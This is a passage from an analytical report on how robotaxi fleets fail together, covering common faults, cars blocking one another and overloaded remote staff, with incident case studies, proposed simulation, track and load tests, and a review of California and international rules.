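Human-driven cars made up much of the gridlock, so it is hard to say how much the robotaxis added. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor thought their contribution was large enough to raise with the state. The flat batteries were common-cause failures, because one traffic jam drained many cars. A self-driving car's computers and sensors keep using power while it stands still. Engineers could have measured this power use with one car in a long queue, or calculated it. They would still have needed to ask how many cars the company would send to the fireworks and how much charge each would have on arrival.

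Sometimes a single stretch of road triggers the failure. In April 2024, six Waymos blocked a freeway on-ramp at Potrero Avenue in San Francisco, and human drivers got out and moved traffic cones to get past them. Waymo told the news site TechCrunch that the first car had met a road closure marked by cones on its way back to the depot, and that the only other route was the freeway. The human drivers were masking the failure by rearranging the road around the stalled cars, but it was noticed because someone posted the scene online.

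*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymos drove into the same freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026. The California DMV considered the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to workers there, while Waymo pointed out that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. This was a common-cause failure, in which one confusing layout led three cars with the same software to make the same mistake. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, so discovering the fault did not require a large fleet.

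Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) describes another case, in which several Waymos blocked junctions on flooded streets during heavy rain on 18 November. One stood in the middle of a flooded crosswalk while drivers went around it. Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 am. In May the company had recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. That update, prompted by one car's mistake, may have helped cause the November blockages by making cars across the fleet less likely to enter water. This is a guess, since Waymo has not published the cause, but engineers could test it by running the old and new software through the same flooded streets in simulation.

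Identical software can make one car after another block the same awkward corner, as may have happened in Culver City, near Los Angeles. Over several days in early 2026, residents saw a series of Waymos get stuck while turning right at the same junction, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The cause is unknown. The cars seem to have failed one at a time, so this was not a fleet failure, but it would become one if thirty of them had to make that turn at once, as might happen after a match if there were a stadium nearby.

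### Sorting the cases

One way to classify these incidents is to ask whether a car would still have failed with no other robotaxis around. In Wuhan it would have, because the lost connection or the command would have affected it anyway. In the San Francisco blackout, a lone Waymo would probably have received its reply within moments and driven on, which makes the backlog an overload even though a single power failure set it off. In the parking lot, a lone car would not have honked, because there would have been no other robotaxis to honk at.

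| Incident | Robotaxis | Main kind of failure | Basis for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise server, June 2022 | Nearly 60 | Common cause | Internal messages |
| North Beach, August 2023 | About 10 | Common cause | Company statement |
| Potrero on-ramp, April 2024 | 6 | Probably common cause | Company statement |
| Parking-lot honking, 2024 | Several | Interaction | Company statement |
| Amazon van, November 2024 | 4 | Probably interaction | Video |
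| Dead-end street, December 2025 | 3 | Probably interaction | Video and company statement |
| Blackout, December 2025 | Some of 829 | Overload | Company filing and city records |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Over 100 | Common cause | Conflicting reports |
| Fireworks, July 2026 | Dozens | Common cause | Company statement |
| Construction zone, November 2026 | 3 | Common cause | Regulator |
| Floods, November 2026 | Several | Common cause | Videos |

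Seven of the eleven cases are definite or probable common-cause failures, three are interaction failures with varying certainty, and one is an overload. The largest interaction failure of known size involved four cars. Every case with ten or more cars is either one of those seven or the overload.

These proportions are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. A hundred robotaxis stopped on a ring road will make the news, but two that hesitate at a narrow gap for a minute until an assistant intervenes probably won't. Interaction failures are therefore the kind most likely to be missing from the list. The table does show that nearly all the damage so far has come from events that affected many cars at once, and very little from cars reacting to one another.

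The worst failures also fell into more than one category. In San Francisco, a power failure caused a backlog of requests, and the waiting cars then blocked traffic, including other robotaxis. In Wuhan, the stop led passengers to call a helpline that could not handle their calls. Testing each kind of failure separately would miss these sequences. Smith's complaint that operators may treat each car as an independent case applies here, because once cars block one another, the order in which staff free them matters.

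### Who paid for the lessons

Supporters of growing fleets in steps predict that problems will appear early, while they are small. The record of interaction failures supports this prediction. Three such failures caused a light scrape, some blocked drivers and some lost sleep, and Waymo changed its software in response at least once. These failures tend to start small because robotaxis meet each other more often as the fleet grows.

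Growing a fleet in steps limits the damage from a power failure, festival or flood only if the event happens to come early, while the fleet is still small. A city may go years without a large blackout, and a company can multiply its fleet in the meantime. Judging by Waymo's recalls, its national fleet more than doubled between May and December 2025. If the substation had burned in the spring, the same weakness in the confirmation checks might have stopped a few dozen cars and been seen as a minor nuisance.

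When fleet failures were discovered late, the public bore much of the harm. Firefighters moved cars, dispatchers waited on hold, and someone waited 40 extra minutes for an ambulance. SFMTA's filing doesn't include that patient's outcome. In Wuhan, passengers sat in stopped cars on a fast elevated road, where one hard rear-end collision could have killed somebody. No injuries were reported there, partly because of luck.

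The same fleet also prevents crashes, as Waymo's defenders can fairly point out. If its average reduction of about three injury crashes per million miles also held in the Bay Area, its 53.5 million driverless miles there through 2025 would have avoided about 165 injury crashes. One evening's delays are unlikely to outweigh that benefit. But the benefit doesn't excuse the delays, because Waymo could have prepared its hotline assistants by sending them a few thousand artificial requests, without taking any cars off the road.

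The delays also happen outside rare emergencies. San Francisco's emergency department records dozens of robotaxi incidents every month, and the city's bus drivers have logged more than 100 problems with Waymos, according to GSMinfo. It also cites an estimate by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, that each delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. Many of these incidents probably involve a single car in the wrong place, but they still take up the time of remote staff, roadside crews and dispatchers, who have less to spare when many cars stop at once.

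Operators have also learned unevenly from each incident. After the blackout, Waymo sensibly fixed how its cars handle blackouts, but that fix couldn't help cars that ran out of charge after a fireworks display. The hotline is more worrying because the city had found it inadequate in June 2025, and in December the city's dispatchers were on hold again, with far more cars in the street.

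## Tests that could expose fleet failures before they happen

A few people with telephones could have tested that hotline. On the evening of the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times in five hours, according to SFMTA, or about six times an hour. Waymo could have made as many calls at any time after the June failure and timed how long each one stayed on hold. Other callers may have been in the queue during the December blackout, so a fair test would have needed some extra calls.

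Tests for deadlocks take more equipment, and simulation is the cheapest place to start.

### Replaying street scenes with copies

The replay test suggested earlier, in which a second copy of the driving software takes over the human's car, can use the recordings that a robotaxi company already has of meetings at narrow gaps and four-way stops. Engineers would run it in four steps:

1. They pick meetings in which the two vehicles' paths crossed and at least one slowed for the other.
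2. They rerun each meeting with the human's car on its recorded path. If the simulated robotaxi doesn't do roughly what the real one did, the simulator is wrong about that scene, and they drop it.
3. They rewind to about ten seconds before the meeting and let the second copy drive the other car to wherever the human was going.
4. They repeat the run with slightly different sensor delays, speeds and arrival times.

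The main measure is how long both cars take to get clear. A run fails if the cars touch, if either requests remote help, or if they are still stuck after 20 seconds. With 1,000 meetings, 20 variations of each and 30 seconds a run, the test needs about 167 hours of computing, which 100 computers would finish in under two hours. Most of the cost is staff time spent reconstructing the scenes.

The industry has other reasons to fund that work. At the carmaker that Song and colleagues studied, five practitioners used a five-point scale to rate twelve open questions about testing. The question of how to make simulation credible scored 4.2. The question of how to tell when several vehicles that react to one another have been tested enough scored 2.8, tied for the lowest score.

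Replay is limited by what the robotaxi recorded. It recorded the street from its own position, so engineers have to guess what the second car would have seen from the other side of a parked van. The recordings also come from human traffic, so they can't contain a queue of thirty robotaxis outside a stadium.

Mobileye's researchers objected that simulated people don't behave like real ones. Replaying recorded traffic partly avoids this problem by removing the human driver whose behaviour matters most. The problem remains when anyone else is in the scene, because recorded road users can't react, so a recorded cyclist will ride straight through a simulated car that has stopped in the cycle lane. Engineers can discard runs in which a recorded road user would have had to react, but the remaining runs are mostly on quiet streets.

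### Several cars on a closed track

Tests on a closed track use cars with real sensors and brakes. Engineers can use parked cars, cones and paint to create a street with one narrow gap, a four-way stop, and a dead end where cars have to turn round. They vary the number of cars, when and in what order they arrive, where they are going, and how well they can see one another. Safety drivers touch the controls only to prevent a collision, and remote staff don't answer requests for help, because human help would mask the failures that the test is meant to find.

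If a run takes three minutes, including the return to the start, a crew can complete 160 in an eight-hour day. If none of them produces a failure, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.9 percent. That limit is far too high to rule out a jam that happens once in 10,000 meetings.

Track time is better spent checking the simulator. Engineers could choose 40 simulated runs that jammed and 40 that did not, and stage all 80 on the track without telling the crew which are which. If 30 of the jams recur and only one of the other runs jams, engineers can place some trust in the simulator's results for the thousands of runs that nobody will stage. If only three recur, most of the simulated jams were artefacts of the simulator.

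A track test still misses pedestrians, bad weather and any layout that nobody built.

### Other makers' cars and other versions

Cavaleri and colleagues warn that putting several automated cars in one scene greatly increases the number of combinations to test. If four companies each have two software versions, there are 330 possible combinations of four cars at a four-way stop. Testers of ordinary software often deal with this problem by testing every pair instead of every combination. Eight driving systems make 36 pairs, counting each system paired with itself. Testing each pair on three street layouts with five arrival timings would take 540 runs, or less than four days on a track. If one company replaced a version, testing the eight new pairs would take 120 runs, which fit into a day.

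Testing cars in pairs would not reveal failures that involve three cars, such as the overtaking collision that DoppelTest found. Simulating a random sample of larger groups could catch some of these but not all, which is one reason to limit fleets as well as test them.

Engineers also need to compare each software update with the version it replaces. Song and colleagues describe CoCoMagic, a tool that runs two versions of a driving system through the same slightly altered scenes and searches for rule violations that differ between them. Practitioners thought it could help them check that an update hadn't broken something that used to work. For a fleet, engineers should add runs in which cars with the old version encounter cars with the new one, because both will be on the street while an update spreads.

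Companies may refuse to test with rivals because they want to protect their software. On a track, competitors would see only what anybody can see on a public street. In simulation, a neutral laboratory could let each company run its software on its own computers, send it simulated sensor data and receive only steering and braking commands. Slow connections need not affect the results. CommonRoad, the simulation framework that Cavaleri and colleagues used, advances in steps of a tenth of a simulated second, regardless of how much real time passes. Companies might still fear embarrassment, so the laboratory could report each failure only to the two companies involved and the regulator.

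### An example test plan

Suppose a company wants to know how its cars handle a four-way stop as the share of automated cars rises. It takes eight of its cars to a track and puts a hired driver in each. In each run, either the software or the person drives each car. Because someone sits at every wheel, the drivers can't easily tell which other cars are automated, so they have less reason to treat those cars differently.

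| Cars at the junction | Automated cars, step by step | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 180 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 300 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 300 |

Each step has 60 runs. The whole plan has 780 runs, which take 39 hours, or about five working days. Engineers draw up 60 schedules of arrival times and turns for each number of cars and use the same schedules at every share of self-driving cars, so a difference between shares can't come from harder turns. They spread the baseline runs, which have only human drivers, over all five days to see whether the drivers get quicker with practice.

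The engineers record three outcomes:

- **Collision.** Any contact between two cars, however light.
- **Waiting time.** The time from the first car's stop until the last car has left, and the longest wait of any single car.
- **Deadlock.** No car has moved for 20 seconds although the junction is empty, and the logs show a loop of cars waiting for one another.

Requests for help go into the log but get no answer for 60 seconds, after which a marshal clears the junction.

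The company sets the limits before the first run. Any contact stops testing until the engineers know the cause. If a second deadlock occurs within a step, or the slowest tenth of runs takes more than twice as long as the slowest tenth of the baseline, the crew finishes the step but does not raise the share of self-driving cars until the software has changed.

If the software deadlocks in one meeting out of ten, a step of 60 runs has a 99 percent chance of producing at least two deadlocks. If it deadlocks in one out of a hundred, the chance is 12 percent. The plan therefore catches frequent faults but usually misses rare ones. Even if a step produces no deadlocks, the upper limit on the deadlock rate is still 5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent for four automated cars would take 300 runs without a deadlock, or 15 hours on the track.

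Engineers can learn more from how deadlocks vary with the share of automated cars than from the total number of deadlocks. Suppose four cars never deadlock when one, two or three of them are automated, but deadlock six times in 60 runs when all four are. A single human driver was enough to prevent the deadlocks, so the company has directly measured how human drivers mask the failure. The software would have passed if the company had only tested shares up to 75 percent.

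With eight cars, two on each side, only the four at the front can form the loop. If engineers place the cars at random, all four front cars are automated in 21 percent of runs when 75 percent of the cars are automated, and in 1.4 percent of runs when half are. The same fault would appear at a 75 percent share with eight cars but not with four, so engineers have to log where each car stood.

Eight cars are about 0.2 percent of Waymo's fleet. If the track and a crew of 20 cost $40,000 a day, which is a guess, the plan would cost $200,000. It covers only one junction, one company and one software version, and the drivers know they are in a test. After a software update, the company could repeat only the 60 runs that use four automated cars, which would take three hours.

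### Flooding the remote staff

To test whether remote staff become overloaded, engineers send them artificial requests built from recorded scenes. The engineers vary the number of requests, how suddenly they arrive, how long each takes to answer, and how many staff are absent. They measure how long replies take and how many cars would be waiting. They should also include requests that ought to be refused, because staff under pressure may start approving everything.

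Tests need to use a much higher load than engineers might expect. In the earlier example of 800 robotaxis, a blackout raised requests from 2 an hour to 400, but staff could answer only 300. A test at ten times normal demand would have sent them just 20 an hour and missed the problem. Engineers should raise the load until the queue stops shrinking, then work out what conditions could produce that many requests. They might count the system as failing when more than one request in twenty waits longer than a minute.

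A program that sends 400 requests an hour regardless of the traffic would be unrealistic, because cars waiting for help don't reach any more dark traffic signals but may block other cars, which then request help too. The test therefore needs a traffic simulation to determine which car sends the next request.

A load test can also vary the order of replies to check how well an operator sorts its queue, which Smith suspects the industry does badly. Suppose six robotaxis ask for help, car A is blocking the other five, and one assistant needs two minutes to answer each request. If the assistant answers A first, all six are moving after 12 minutes. If the assistant answers A last, the other five are still blocked when they get their replies and have to ask again. A moves after 12 minutes, and the last car moves after 22.

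This is probably the cheapest test. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time. A two-hour exercise with 70 off-duty assistants would take 140 hours of work, and the regular shift would keep looking after the real cars. The company should flood the first-responder hotline and the passenger helpline in the same exercise, since both will be busy along with the remote assistants in a real emergency.

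The exercise can't show whether replies reach the cars or whether the cars act on them. Smith points out that a local power cut could take down wireless communications altogether, in which case the number of assistants on duty would make no difference.

### Cutting the network, the power and the central service

In a common-cause drill, engineers cut off something every car depends on, such as the mobile network, the power at a depot, the map service or the server that assigns trips. They vary how long the loss lasts, whether it is total or partial, and where the cars are when it starts.

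The first drill needs only one car on a closed road. Engineers cut its connection on a straight stretch, on a bridge and in the middle of a junction, and record where it stops and whether it can move again by itself. A stop in a traffic lane counts as a failure if the car could have reached the kerb.

A second drill uses perhaps ten cars in a depot. Its most useful part may be restoring the service, because all the cars contact the server at once when the connection returns. A server that can handle 1,000 messages spread over an hour may not be able to handle 1,000 in the same second. The drill ends when every car is working normally again.

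Engineers can feed the behaviour of a single car into a traffic simulation of a whole district. This lets them study what happens when 500 robotaxis lose their connection at rush hour, which nobody should test on real streets. For example, if 200 cars look for a place to stop and there are only 120 free spaces, 80 will be left standing in the road.

A separate drill should test what happens when a depot loses power. On the day of the blackout, Waymo started recalling cars at about 3 pm, two hours before requests for help surged, because its own facilities had lost electricity. Switching off the chargers at one depot for an evening would show where the cars go when they can't charge there.

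Companies can also rehearse an order to evacuate their cars from an area. During the fire near Grant Avenue that day, San Francisco sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm telling operators to keep their cars away, but at 5:43 dispatchers were phoning Waymo about a car that fully blocked the street. In a drill, the city would send such a message on a quiet night and time how long the last car took to leave.

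These drills cost little apart from lost fares, but they test only faults that somebody has imagined. A company can limit the damage from an unexpected software fault by sending each update to a few cars first, but this doesn't protect the fleet against a phone network failure.

### Where such tests exist

The nearest thing to a public multi-maker trial on city-like streets was a race for self-driving cars that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in November 2007 at a disused air base in California. Cars from eleven teams shared the roads with one another and with human drivers. MIT's car was passing Cornell's, which had stopped and then started moving again, when the two collided at low speed. This failure appeared within a few hours, but it might not have appeared in years of driving each car alone.

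More recent track tests with several cars, such as those at ZalaZONE in Hungary, have mostly studied cruise control in a single lane. Universities including Cambridge and Aachen have built indoor roads for fleets of up to about 20 model cars. Researchers can run a junction used only by automated cars there all day, and a crash costs very little. Such a laboratory is a good place to test a rule for taking turns, but the model cars use neither the sensors nor the driving software of a robotaxi, so it is a poor place to test a commercial fleet.

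A search found no published test that put two robotaxi companies' cars on one track, and none that measured how remote staff handle a surge of requests. Companies may run such tests privately. Waymo told the utilities commission that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and over 100 specialists on call. It said these teams plan and prepare for crises, but did not describe any exercises or their results.

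Carmakers' testing may be moving in the right direction. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' study liked a method in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car under test, because their company was already moving away from fixed scripts. A company that has built a simulator with reactive vehicles could add a second copy of its own software much more easily than one starting from recordings.

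### What California requires

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 rules, comes closer to requiring fleet tests than the summaries suggest. The safety case must describe how quickly remote staff respond, the average and maximum delay on the link to the cars, and how the company tests its incident plans, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. The company must also describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available at a given time. That description "may include" expected fleet size, but doesn't have to.

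All of these are descriptions. The California DMV writes in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the changes made during consultation, that it wants an account of how the evidence supports the safety case rather than all the evidence, which can be long and highly technical. A company could describe a load test without reporting the results.

An existing rule could support multi-vehicle tests as written. Before testing on public roads, a company must test its cars under controlled conditions that simulate the intended operating conditions as closely as practicable. The rules define operating conditions to include the presence or absence of certain traffic characteristics. The share of cars that are automated is a traffic characteristic, so the department could reasonably ask a company that plans to put 500 cars in one district to test them around other automated cars first, although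 the rules don't mention such a test explicitly.

The reporting rules would leave out many fleet failures. A "vehicle immobilization" counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. In the San Francisco blackout, at most 63 of the 1,593 stoppages would have counted. The utilities commission's definition of a stoppage is better suited to deadlocks and overloads, because it includes cars that later drive on by themselves.

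California has also dropped its requirement to report every time a safety driver switched the automation off, saying these reports gave no meaningful safety insight. Companies now report takeovers prompted by a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This sensibly filters out routine takeovers. But if a safety driver steps in because two robotaxis are waiting for each other, the stand-off may go unreported, since neither car may have malfunctioned.

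Stricter emergency rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California DMV says companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Thirty-one phone calls would now test compliance with the law. Companies must also instruct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of being ordered to do so. After industry comments, the department aligned its definition with state law, which covers only the instruction, so a company could comply while its cars sat in gridlock inside the zone.

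Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the department at first wanted every remote assistant to have a special permit. The final rule requires one only for remote drivers, while assistants need an ordinary driving licence. The number of assistants on duty probably matters more for overload than which permits or licences they hold.

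### Demands after the blackout and the industry's reply

Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, wants regulators to demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly", according to Cyprus Mail. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Both would require further permits once a fleet passes a certain size, but neither gave a number in the Cyprus Mail report.

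A paper co-written by Matthew Wansley of the Cardozo School of Law, quoted in Smart Cities Dive (2025), proposes compulsory simulations of how companies would respond to different emergencies. The requirement would also cover companies that supply automated driving for private cars. San Francisco's transport agency wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet, along with tabletop exercises and, where a city requests them, exercises on the road. The agency observes that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending, which is a good argument for tying the tests to permits instead of relying on goodwill.

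Waymo called the blackout a unique challenge, but Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". In its filing to the commission, Waymo said it saw no safety or reliability issue from the event that the rulemaking should address, and pointed to the alerts and blackout mode it had already introduced. It also opposed a new 30-day attestation whenever it changes its operating area in a way that affects its passenger safety plan, on the grounds that its cars already have experience on California's roads.

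The fixes are useful, and a regulator who wrote rules only for dark traffic lights would be preparing for an emergency that has already happened. But Waymo's argument depends on experience carrying over from a smaller fleet to a larger one, and the blackout is evidence that it may not. A test at the larger fleet's load would show whether it does, while leaving Waymo free to decide how to build its system.

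So far the commission has concentrated on other matters. In August 2026, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and Waymo's new Ojai vehicle. Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed new rules on exemptions, reinstating permits, changes of operating area, airports and purpose-built vehicles. Its list of issues includes neither power failures nor fleet tests. The commission could vote on the proposal as early as 8 October, but the proceeding would stay open, so those subjects could still come up.

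### Rules elsewhere

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulations set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the systems. One of the two texts, a technical regulation, calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety case, and monitoring after the cars are in service, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

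According to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said at a session in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. A national authority could therefore ask for evidence about fleets, but a company could also comply with the drafts without testing two of its cars together.

Other rules limit numbers or staffing without testing a fleet:

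- **European Union.** Regulation 2022/1426 originally allowed approval of fully automated cars only in small series, which meant up to 1,500 of one type a year. That is a limit on production, and all 1,500 could go to the same city.
- **China.** The transport ministry's guidelines of December 2023 called for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. Waymo's 70 assistants for 3,000 cars come to one for every 43. The Chinese ratio is a crude protection against overload and none against a common fault, as Wuhan showed. Afterwards the authorities stopped issuing new licences for months.
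- **United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures a car against a careful and competent human driver, and provides for licensing the companies that operate cars with nobody in charge on board. The comparison with one driver fits crashes better than deadlocks.
- **United States.** Federal oversight has worked mainly through crash reports and recalls, which come after the event.

A search found no rule in any of these places that requires a multi-vehicle test or proof of performance in an emergency. But it found little about national rules made in 2026, so such a rule may exist.

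### Growing a fleet as an experiment

Adding cars in steps can be a test if the company decides beforehand how large each step will be, what it will measure and which results will make it stop adding cars. Otherwise, the company can explain away bad results after it sees them.

Under the exposure rule, doubling a small fleet on the same streets produces about 16 times as many meetings between four robotaxis. A company that wants these meetings only to double at each step should expand its fleet by about 19 percent at a time. A fleet of 1,000 would then reach 2,000 in four steps.

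This limit would hardly slow anyone down. With one step a month, a fleet could still grow eightfold in a year. Waymo reportedly plans to go from 8,000 cars to 20,000 during 2027, which is only two and a half times as many. The limit would have to apply to each district, because that is where the cars meet. A company that put 200 cars into a new neighbourhood on the first day would break the limit even if its national fleet had not grown.

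At each step, engineers track the number of encounters between automated cars, the share still unresolved after 20 seconds, requests for help per car, and delays to emergency vehicles. A stopping rule might freeze the size of a district's fleet if the unresolved share doubles, and reduce the fleet if robotaxis delay an ambulance twice in a month. The main drawback is that the cars kept off the road might have prevented crashes, which is a reason to freeze one district's fleet instead of a whole city's.

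Adding cars in steps is a poor way to find failures caused by overload or by one event that affects many cars at once, because a quiet month doesn't show how the fleet would handle a blackout. Before adding cars, a company should therefore test its remote staff with as many requests as the larger fleet would send on a terrible day. For example, a company moving from 1,000 cars to 1,190 would need a load test sized for 1,190.

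A stopping rule can also work within a single evening. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after requests surged. With a rule to stop accepting new trips once the typical reply time had stayed above one minute for ten minutes, Waymo might have acted half an hour sooner. The rule would also have to specify where the cars go, since suspending the service left many of them in the road.

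California's DMV can already cap the size of a fleet, restrict where it drives or limit its speed when public safety requires it. To use a cap in an experiment, the department would need to set it before anything went wrong and have counts of how often automated cars meet in each district.
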